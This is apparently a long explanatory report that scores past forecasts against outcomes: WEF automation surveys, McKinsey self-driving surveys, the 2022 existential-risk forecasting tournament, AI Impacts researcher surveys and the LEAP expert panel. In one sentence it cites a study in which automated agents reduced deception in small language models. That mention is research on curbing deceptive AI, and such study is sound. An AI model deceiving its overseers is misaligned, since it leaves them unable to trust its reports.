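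But Sammartino thought the panel's forecast for driverless cars was too low. He expected them to make up significantly more than 10% of American cars, perhaps more than half, because owners could sleep on the way, drink after work and rent the car out when they were not using it. He was again reasoning from incentives, and he did not account for the time it takes to make the technology work and to replace a fleet of more than 250 million vehicles. Thinking about human behaviour made his forecasts more accurate when people had reasons to resist a technology, but less accurate when they had reasons to want one that did not yet exist.

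He also disliked the method of averaging opinions, since the result may not match any single respondent's view. The storage forecast supports his criticism: 91% of respondents expected unlimited free storage by 2025 and 8.2% said it would never come, which leaves under 1% who expected it later. The average date of 2018 does not reflect the view of the 8.2%, who have been right so far.

### A snapshot that readers took as a prediction

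The Forum can reply that it was not forecasting. It wrote in an article about the year after the 2014 Davos meeting that "we do not make predictions". *Deep Shift* presents the survey as a snapshot of expectations. A member of the Forum's council wrote on the day the report was published that the speed of the changes was hard to predict and that the aim was to raise awareness.

Journalists paid little attention to such caveats. TechRepublic's *The 21 technology tipping points that will transform our world* said without qualification that an implantable phone would be on sale by 2023. Nextgov's *Tech Experts Predict What 2025 Will Look Like* reprinted the whole list as what the experts believed "we'll reach" in ten years, although most of them did not expect an AI board member by then.

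The Forum encouraged this reading. O'Halloran called the results startling and proposed using "this picture of the future" as the starting point for work on jobs, security and government. The picture included too much automation of cars and audits, so anyone who used it to plan for 2025 would have prepared for the wrong problems. Forecasts can raise awareness without accurate dates, but people need accurate dates to decide what to prepare for first.

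In January 2017 the World Economic Forum's *Does Davos always get things wrong?* discussed a joke by the economist Kenneth Rogoff that the conventional wisdom at Davos is always wrong. The article was a response to Donald Trump's election and Britain's vote to leave the European Union, which few participants had expected a year earlier. It defends the Forum by citing earlier warnings that proved sound, such as its founder Klaus Schwab's 1996 warning of a backlash against globalisation. It lists successes without counting failures, so it can't show how often the Forum is right, and it doesn't mention the 21 tipping points.

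In the same article, the psychologist Molly Crockett of Oxford attributed the failures to forecasters focusing too much on material interests and too little on emotion, a complaint similar to Sammartino's. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies the accuracy of experts, said that they would struggle to beat "a simple extrapolation algorithm".

Internet access is the only item with an official record long enough to test Tetlock's remark. About 16% of the world's people were online in 2005 and 43% in 2015, by the figures available then. A straight line through these two points gives 70% for 2025. The actual figure was 74%, four points higher, while the panel's average date implied at least 90%. In 2015 there was no fleet of driverless cars to measure, so there was no trend to extend.

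## Repeated industry surveys on workplace automation and self-driving cars

The World Economic Forum asked about its 21 tipping points only once, but every two or three years it repeats another survey, in which large employers estimate how much of their companies' work machines do now and how much they will do a few years later. The consultancy McKinsey has run a similar series of surveys of people in the self-driving industry since 2021. Later rounds of these surveys can be used to check earlier forecasts. Both groups expected automation to come sooner than it did, and then moved their dates back.

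### Four rounds of estimates from employers

The World Economic Forum published its first *Future of Jobs* report in 2016. Since 2018 it has asked executives how working time in their companies is divided between people and machines, including software. The respondents are mainly chief executives and heads of human resources, according to *The Future of Jobs Report 2018*.

| Report | Employers | Their workers | Economies | Machines' share at the time | Forecast share |
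|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 300 | Over 15 million | 20 | 29% | 42% by 2022, 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | About 300 | 8 million | 26 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 803 | 11.3 million | 45 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | Over 1,000 | 14.1 million | 55 | 22%, plus 30% shared with people | 34%, plus 33% shared with people, by 2030 |

Fortune (2018) reported the size of the first sample, and The Star's *Machines to 'do half of all work tasks by 2025'* (2020) reported the size of the second.

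Employers surveyed in 2018 expected the share of tasks done by machines to rise by 13 percentage points in four years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025* (2018). Two surveys later, when employers answered in 2022 and 2023, the share had risen by five points. Employers surveyed in 2020 expected a rise of 14 points in five years. About halfway through that period, the share had risen by one point, compared with the seven or so that a steady rise would have produced.

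The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* acknowledges that the pace of automation "contradicts expectations" from 2020. It adds that the 2020 report came out during the Covid lockdowns, when respondents expected a lot of automation. But the lockdowns can't be the main reason for the high forecast, because two years before the pandemic employers had given an even higher figure for 2025, the 52% reported in the Star Tribune's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025*.

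In 2023 employers lowered their forecast to 42% by 2027. The 2018 respondents had expected 42% by 2022, so the expected date for reaching that level moved back five years between the two reports. The forecast for information and data processing, which employers thought easiest to automate, changed similarly. In 2018 they expected machines to do 62% of it by 2022, and in 2023 they expected 65% by 2027, according to the World Economic Forum.

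The Forum had been less open about an earlier revision. Between 2018 and 2020, employers lowered their forecast of the share of work machines would do in 2025 from 52% to 47%, so people would still do more than machines. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) nevertheless presented the result as confirming a central finding from 2018, that people and machines would do equal shares of the work by 2025.

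### Scoring the forecasts for 2025

Employers answered the next survey in late 2024, close to the target date. It added a third category, for work that people and technology do together. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) gives the results as 47% of work done mainly by people, 22% mainly by technology and 30% by both together. The measured accuracy of the earlier forecasts depends on how a reviewer counts that 30%.

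| Forecast for 2025 | Shared work counts as people's (machines 22%) | Shared work split evenly (machines 37%) | Shared work counts as machines' (machines 52%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, made in 2018 | 30 points too high | 15 points too high | Exactly right |
| 47%, made in 2020 | 25 points too high | 10 points too high | 5 points too low |

Splitting the shared work evenly is the most plausible of the three options. Counting it all as people's work would mean that the machines' share fell from 34% to 22% in two years, and counting it all as machines' work would mean that the share rose to 52%. Neither change is likely in that time. An even split gives a rise of three points, in line with the slow growth before it.

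A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the executives' forecasts. For 2022, the executives were eight points too high, while a forecast of no change from 2018 would have been five points too low. For 2025, if shared work is split evenly between people and machines, the executives surveyed in 2020 were off by ten points and a forecast of no change would have been off by four. The executives' 2025 forecasts were more accurate only if machines get credit for more than about 60% of the shared work.

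### Changes that weaken the comparison

The average company in the survey had about 50,000 employees in 2018 and about 14,000 in 2023, and the number of economies more than doubled over the same period. Smaller companies in poorer countries probably automate less, so the newcomers may have lowered the average and hidden some progress at companies that took part in both rounds. There is some support for this in the 2025 round, in which 77% of employers in high-income economies planned to speed up automation, compared with 57% in lower-middle-income ones, according to the World Economic Forum. But the newcomers would have to be very different from the rest to explain most of the gap between 34% and 42%.

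The survey question was also ambiguous. According to the World Economic Forum's guide to the 2023 data, it asked what proportion of the time spent on a task "cannot be automated" and therefore falls to people. Some executives might have answered based on the work machines already did, and others based on the work machines could do if the company bought them. The second group would have overstated current automation, and perhaps future automation as well.

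A more basic problem is that nobody measures the share of work that machines do. The "actual" figures are the impressions of another group of executives, who may not know well how their staff spend their time. A head of human resources would find it hard to say whether machines do 29% or 34% of the work in a bank. The consistent direction of the misses is therefore better evidence than their exact size.

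The Forum's better-known forecasts of jobs gained and lost are harder still to check. The four reports forecast:

- 133 million new jobs and 75 million lost by 2022;
- 97 million new and 85 million lost by 2025;
- 69 million new and 83 million lost by 2027;
- 170 million new and 92 million lost by 2030.

The forecast net change in jobs went from a gain of 58 million to a loss of 14 million and then to a gain of 78 million. The later totals include the effects of ageing populations and climate policy, while the 2020 total covers only the division of work between people and machines. Statisticians count how many people have jobs but can't easily say how many jobs a particular cause created.

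### Whether employers underestimated generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, around the time employers were answering the survey for the 2023 report. If employers ever forecast too little change, they most likely did so in that survey.

The respondents were right about the direction of change. They expected less automation of physical work than respondents in earlier rounds had, and more automation of reasoning, communicating and coordinating. They thought machines would do 35% of reasoning and decision-making by 2027. The Forum's staff treated the effect of generative AI as an open question. They cited studies in which language models could already automate 15% of tasks, and possibly 50% with extra software to correct their errors.

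Employers' plans to adopt AI hardly changed, however. In the full 2020 report, the share of companies that told the World Economic Forum they were likely to adopt AI by 2025 ranged from 62% in agriculture and food to 95% in digital communications, with a simple average of 78% across 14 industries. In 2023 about 75% of companies expected to adopt it by 2027. So the date for a similar level of adoption moved back two years while the technology was improving quickly.

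The forecasts for particular occupations show the clearest sign of an underestimate. In 2023 employers expected moderate growth in the number of graphic designers. In the next round they put graphic designers just outside the ten fastest-declining roles, along with legal secretaries, who were not on the 2023 list. World Economic Forum staff thought this might illustrate what generative AI can do. The Forum also reported that the share of employers who called AI and big data a core skill for their workforce rose by 17 percentage points in two years, to 45%.

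These are changes of opinion, not outcomes. Employers' new view of graphic designers shows only that they no longer believed their forecast from two years earlier, and the new view may also turn out to be wrong.

For the overall share of work automated, the 2023 forecast may be the first in the series that is roughly on course. A steady rise from 34% to the forecast 42% would have reached about 37% by the end of 2024, which matches the estimate from splitting shared work evenly between people and machines. Employers also seemed in no greater hurry, since the share planning to speed up automation fell from 80% in 2023 to 73%.

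The forecasts for 2030 are bolder again. Employers expect the share of work done mainly by technology to rise by 12 percentage points in five years, and attribute over 80% of the fall in people's share to automation rather than to people and machines working together. The surveys' record suggests this is too fast. But that record comes from a period of slower progress, and employers answered before AI systems could do long office and programming tasks by themselves. Employers also listed software developers among the fastest-growing roles to 2030, which now looks like one of their less certain forecasts.

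### Three surveys of the self-driving industry

McKinsey asks its survey respondents for dates, so its surveys show more directly how expectations moved. Engineers grade self-driving systems by level. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver in certain places and conditions. "L2+" is the industry's name for the more capable Level 2 systems.

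McKinsey surveyed 75 executives from carmakers, suppliers, transport companies and software firms in 2021 for *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*. It repeated the survey in summer 2023 for *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* and again for *Where to next?*. Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* reported that 91 decision-makers, 43 of them European, answered the third survey in January 2025.

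| Expected date | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later, between highway hubs | 2028 to 2031 | 2032 |
| Level 4 driving in private cars | 2024 or 2025, on highways | 2030, in cities | 2032, in cities |
| Average change since the previous survey | | 2 to 3 years later | 1 to 2 years later |

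McKinsey reported the 2023 survey's expected date for robotaxis as 2030 when it published that survey, but as 2029 when it published the next one. The latest delay is therefore one year if measured from 2029 and zero if measured from 2030.

Over roughly three and a half years, the industry's expected dates slipped by a total of three to five years on average, or about as fast as time passed. McKinsey's own analysts made similar revisions. In *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?*, they expected driverless trucks to be delayed by "another year".

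The rows for trucks and private cars do not describe quite the same thing in every survey. McKinsey's 2021 date for private cars was for Level 4 driving on highways, which are simpler than city streets, so the seven years between 2025 and 2032 overstate the delay. The 2021 date for trucks was for trips between hubs beside a highway, but later dates are for fully autonomous trucking in general. "2026 or later" is also open-ended, so nobody can calculate an exact error from it.

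Respondents also changed their minds about the obstacles. In both 2021 and 2023, about 60% named regulation as the biggest bottleneck, and the average weight given to technology rose from 26% to 32%. In 2025, respondents ranked high costs first and rated regulation and liability only a medium problem. Their estimates of the investment needed had already risen by 30% to 100% between the first two surveys, and those for trucks rose by a further 50% to 60% in the third. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* also attributes the slow deployment of robotaxis to the cost of software, infrastructure and expansion.

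This is a plausible reason for the early dates. In 2021 the industry seems to have thought that the product was nearly ready and governments were in the way. It then discovered how much work was left. In the 1990s, the Austrian experts closest to an innovation were also the most hopeful about turning it into a business. In McKinsey's first survey, respondents at start-ups also gave earlier dates than those at established companies.

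The share of respondents who expected the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher fell from 52% in 2023 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, 49% expected the market to centre on L2+ by 2035, with the driver still watching the road.

### What had happened by 2026

The forecast for private cars failed. By the end of 2025, no carmaker had sold a car that could drive itself on highways without a driver ready to take over. A few had sold Level 3 systems for limited conditions.

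The robotaxi forecast was much more accurate than the later postponements suggest. The 2021 respondents expected large-scale services in 2026 or later, with China and the United States in the lead, and McKinsey expected them first in city centres with good weather. By the time McKinsey published the third survey, driverless taxis were giving more than 700,000 rides a week, over 450,000 in the United States and over 250,000 in China. Connected Automated Driving also describes the services in some American and Chinese cities as large-scale. If "at scale" means a regular service in several large cities, the date forecast in 2021 was correct.

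On a stricter reading it was too early. The weekly rides come to about 36 million a year, or roughly one for every 300 Uber trips. The 2025 respondents' date of 2030 is for a global rollout, and they expected it to take another three to seven years for robotaxis to become widely available in all regions. Part of the apparent delay may come from this change in the milestone respondents were dating. Connected Automated Driving expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, most of them in the same two countries, which would still not be global use.

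The result for trucks is similar. Aurora, an American company, began to carry freight in Texas without a driver in 2025, one year before the earliest date in the first survey, although it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. The forecast of "2026 or later" was reasonable for first use but too early for trucking companies buying such vehicles in large numbers. In January 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking's *McKinsey Sees Momentum Building in Autonomous Trucking* reported that investors were moving money from electric vehicles into autonomous ones, so the industry was growing more confident even as its published forecasts moved to later dates.

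### What a postponed date shows

When a panel keeps moving its forecast to a later year, its earlier dates were too early, but this does not mean that the technology will never come or that the panel's latest date is worthless.

If an event has the same chance of happening every year and a 50% chance of happening within five years, a forecaster who knows this will name a date five years away. There is about a 66% chance that the event won't happen in the first three years. If it doesn't, the forecaster will again name a date five years away, postponing the forecast by three years without having made a mistake. Only technologies that have failed to arrive get a new date, so a list of postponed forecasts always makes the forecasters look bad.

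This defence works for a single event that might come at any time, such as a laboratory breakthrough. It doesn't help the employers in the Forum's survey, who forecast a gradual change and could have seen from their own earlier answers how slow it was. It helps the self-driving industry only a little, because a large fleet takes years to build and executives know how many cars they have on order.

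The remaining wait, and whether it is getting shorter, is more useful than the predicted date. The expected wait for robotaxis was at least five years in 2021, six or seven in 2023 and five in 2025. For trucks it was at least five years in 2021, up to eight in 2023 and seven in 2025. For private cars in cities it was seven years in both 2023 and 2025. On these figures, robotaxis were getting closer by 2025, trucks only slightly closer and private cars not at all. Japanese experts' predicted date for stopping the spread of cancer similarly stayed roughly 15 years away for decades.

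Even when experts give the same number of years in survey after survey, their forecasts are of little use for predicting the next few years, because an average answer can obscure how unevenly a technology arrives. In January 2025, when the experts moved their date for robotaxis to 2030, people in Phoenix and San Francisco could already order a driverless car.

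## AI forecasts made in 2022

Employers and the self-driving industry expected machines to take over work sooner than they did. In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two other panels forecast the progress of AI. Both mostly expected advances in language and mathematics to come later than they did. One panel took part in a four-month tournament that rewarded accurate forecasts. The other answered AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a questionnaire designed to take about 15 minutes.

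### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, held the tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments but are usually not specialists in the field they are asked about. Most of the experts specialised in existential risks, which are dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others about 2100.

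Tetlock, who had doubted that experts could beat a simple extrapolation, helped organise the tournament. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because forecasters wait so long to learn whether they were right. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded people for accurate forecasts and also for written reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

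Participants first forecast alone, then in teams with others of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and then read another team's arguments. They could revise their answers, as in a Delphi survey, but they also argued directly with each other and had money at stake.

### Four AI results that surprised both groups

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI.

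| Test | What it consists of | Superforecasters | Experts | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% | The best models solve nearly all of them |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | 7.2% | 25% | The best models get about 90%, close to the limit set by mistakes in the test |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories and articles | 20.1% | 43.5% | About as good as careful human readers |
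| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Six hard problems for the world's best school students | 2.3% | 8.6% | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

One result with a probability of 9% proves little, but all four results fell on the same side. If the percentages are the chances of a result at least this good, and if the questions were independent, four results with chances of 20.1% or less would happen about once in 600 tries with well-calibrated forecasts. For the experts, four results with chances of 43.5% or less would happen about once in 28. But the questions weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models raised the scores on all four, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. The institute may also have picked these four to discuss because they were surprising.

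The participants also had some warning of rapid progress. In early 2021 the best model solved about 7% of the MATH problems, and in June 2022, as the tournament began, Google reported that its Minerva model solved 50%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% before the end of 2023. Progress was a little slower than that, with OpenAI's o1 model reaching about 95% in September 2024, but the line was still more accurate than the participants' skeptical forecasts.

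Forecasters have since overestimated progress on other AI tests. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, forecasters predicted in 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would be 85% by the middle of that year, but it was 74.5%.

### Green technology

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, about 30 and 60 times the actual 0.01 million.

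A delay at one plant could account for much of the error in the carbon capture forecast. Stratos, a Texas plant designed to capture half a million tonnes a year, did not start up in 2024 as its owner had planned. When a few large projects make up almost all of a total, the accuracy of a forecast depends mostly on predicting whether those projects will finish on time.

The errors may have gone in opposite directions because hydrogen and carbon capture need expensive equipment that companies must build at full size, while an AI developer can improve a test score without building anything that customers have to install. Two technologies are too few to establish this, however.

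The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where little changed, and less accurate on AI, where a lot did. This difference helps explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

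### Individuals, groups and simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with educated members of the public and with two mechanical rules, one that forecast no change and one that continued the existing trend. Individual participants beat the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, but they did not beat either rule.

The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always forecasts no change gets such questions right without any knowledge of the subject. It would have done very badly on the AI tests, where it would have forecast that models stay as they were in 2022. So the rule's good average doesn't make it a sensible way to forecast AI, and a panel's average over many subjects is weak evidence of its accuracy in one of them.

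Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of person. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the distance from the middle of the ranking to the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median of a panel's forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions. It couldn't correct the forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad, because nearly everyone gave too low a probability that AI would win gold by 2025, and no way of averaging their answers would have produced a high one.

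### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers also hoped that the early results would show whose views about the distant future to trust. The groups had disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both were offered incentives to share their best arguments.

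The early results did not settle the argument, because the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The experts did better on the AI questions, but this is weak evidence that they deserve more trust about AI in general. The four tests amount to little more than one observation, and someone can be right that models will soon pass a mathematics test but wrong about whether those models will kill anyone.

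The next batch of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, but Bostrom's judgement will decide this question. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

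### What AI researchers were asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about when AI will be able to do various things. It ran its first survey in 2016. In summer 2022, 738 researchers replied, 17% of those contacted. In October 2023 it contacted researchers who had published in six conferences and journals instead of two, offered each $50, and got 2,778 replies, or 15%. The payment didn't depend on their answers, so unlike the tournament's participants, they had no financial incentive to be accurate.

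In 2023 each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Respondents therefore did not have to judge whether anybody would want the product, a question that accounts for many of the misses in the World Economic Forum's list. The definition also makes it hard to prove a forecast wrong, since a laboratory might be able to do something it has never tried.

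For each task, the organisers collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each person and fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs. They then averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reaches 50% as the expected date.

### Scoring the milestones

The table gives the 2023 survey's expected dates for AI to do some of the harder tasks without further human help.

| Task | Expected date | Feasible by December 2026? |
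|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Yes |
| Download a language model and improve it by further training | By 2028 | Yes |
| Write a story or novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | About 2030 | Unclear, as no acknowledged AI novel has got there |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American university students | Early 2030s | Yes, since late 2025 |
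| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | Early 2030s | Yes, since 2025 at the latest |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 | Probably |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | No |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | 2042 | Probably |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2045 | Probably |
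| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Yes |

The last row shows the largest error. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which an American institute offers a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The panel had forecast a date 27 years ahead, which was about 24 years too late.

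The agents may have had human help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. But the verdict doesn't depend on this case. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

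The machine-learning paper is rated "probably" because of research that AI agents have already done. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), agents looked for ways to reduce faults such as deception in small language models, and the best of their methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A conference committee might still ask for more originality.

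The panel also got the order wrong. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in the October 2025 journal version of their paper that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems or solved a famous problem. The theorems came first, probably because a computer can reliably check proofs, which lets developers train a model on millions of attempts. Nobody has a comparable check for whether readers will love a novel. Respondents seem to have ranked the tasks by how difficult people find them.

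This scoring is biased because all the dates in the table are still in the future. A reviewer in 2026 can identify forecasts that were too late, but not yet those that were too early. Wiring a house, for example, may well be harder than the panel thought. The bias can't explain the mathematics results, though. If the chance of success were the same every year, an expected wait of 27 years would imply only about a 7% chance of success within the first three, and an expected wait of 22 years about 9%.

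Respondents also forecast some things that had already happened, as the World Economic Forum's panel did. In October 2023 the organisers still asked them when AI would write a simple sorting program in Python from a description and examples, which ChatGPT could already do. The organisers had kept every old task on the list, and their curve-fitting method could only produce future dates.

Changes since the 2016 survey help explain why the dates were late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 panel's dates with what AI could do after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that the panel had been "just right" overall. But according to Grace and colleagues, respondents in the surveys that followed gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier dates for only three. These changes came shortly before progress on language and mathematics sped up.

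After ChatGPT's release, the forecast dates moved earlier again, though only modestly for most tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got an earlier date and 11 a later one, and the average date moved one year earlier. However, AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for AI to write a bestseller fell by more than half.

### All tasks and all jobs

Some respondents also estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

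| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All jobs, 10% chance | All jobs, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The forecast date for all jobs should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in every survey it was more than 60 years later. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the people who answered them.

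Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but list several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who gave a date for the automation of all jobs had first given dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thought about adoption despite being told not to.

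The instruction about disruption is unlikely to explain much, because respondents would have to expect a war or collapse that delays AI by about 70 years. Naming the last job to be automated probably pushed the date back by making people think of the hardest case just before they answered. But it can't be the whole explanation, since respondents had given later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for all tasks before they reached that question. The word "occupation" seems to make people think of everything a worker is responsible for, while "every task" sounds like a list of separate exercises.

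AI researchers may also underrate how easily a machine could do their own work. They predicted that their own occupation would be automated later than the surgeon's. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers.

The form of the question also moved the date for all tasks. Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. In 2023 the people who named years reached 50% after 17 years, and the people who gave probabilities reached it after 34. The organisers don't know which version is more accurate and gave them equal weight in the published date of 2047.

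| Difference between two sets of answers | Effect on the 50% date |
|---|---|
| Asked about all jobs instead of all tasks (2023) | 69 years later |
| Gave probabilities for set years instead of naming years (2023) | 17 years later |
| Answered in 2022 instead of 2023 | 13 years later |
| Took a first degree outside Asia instead of in Asia (2023) | 11 years later |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked a panel when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The panel's 50% date was 2060. The 2016 and 2022 surveys asked about every task, which is a much higher bar, but their 50% dates were almost the same, at 2061 and 2060. Respondents seem to have dated a general idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the definition.

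The analysts' choices matter most for distant dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that an analyst has to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. The half of the panel who gave probabilities for all jobs were asked about years no more than 50 years ahead, but the published date was 93 years away. The later part of their curves therefore comes from the formula the analysts chose, not from their answers.

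The organisers also estimated a date by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human performance it had covered in that time. An area that had covered half the distance in ten years would, at the same speed, cover the rest in another ten. The median estimate was 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all jobs. It is probably too long, because 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

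## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

AI Impacts draws a largely new sample of researchers for each survey, so when its forecast dates change, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from people changing their minds. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began asking the same people five or six questions a month. It plans to run this project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for at least three years.

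Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that they looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. This makes LEAP the closest AI counterpart to the older panels of prominent people. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of the company employees worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The organisers put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

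Members have more reason to care about accuracy than most earlier panellists had. The organisers pay experts $2,000 a year if they answer every survey, and award prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The organisers also publish in advance what will count as a yes or no for each question.

The panel is still self-selected. The organisers' lists held about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them, or 7%, completed at least one survey. The other respondents joined through routes such as a recommendation from someone already invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. About 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and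 the results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how exciting a person finds AI.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025 the organisers asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, about 51 weeks after the survey closed.

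A 10% chance by the end of 2027 implies a chance of less than 5% in the first year, if the risk is constant. Experts disagreed widely about the later dates, but for 2027 even the most confident tenth gave estimates starting at about 45%. The three medians imply a 50% chance by about 2037, 11 years too late.

Other panels were further off. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of this kind by 2050. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, that date had moved to about 2054, although the event was less than two years away. The 2054 figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review by a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025. LEAP's question was easier than AI Impacts' because AI only had to help, which probably explains part of the difference.

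Many panellists explained their low forecasts by pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. Others thought olympiad medals were no guide, because olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several expected AI to need an entirely new design before it could do creative mathematics. The first argument was reasonable, but it relied on the record of human mathematicians, and the question was whether AI would change it.

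People who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would need 12 to 18 months. A rival company solved it 20 months later. One panellist who gave a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. He had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

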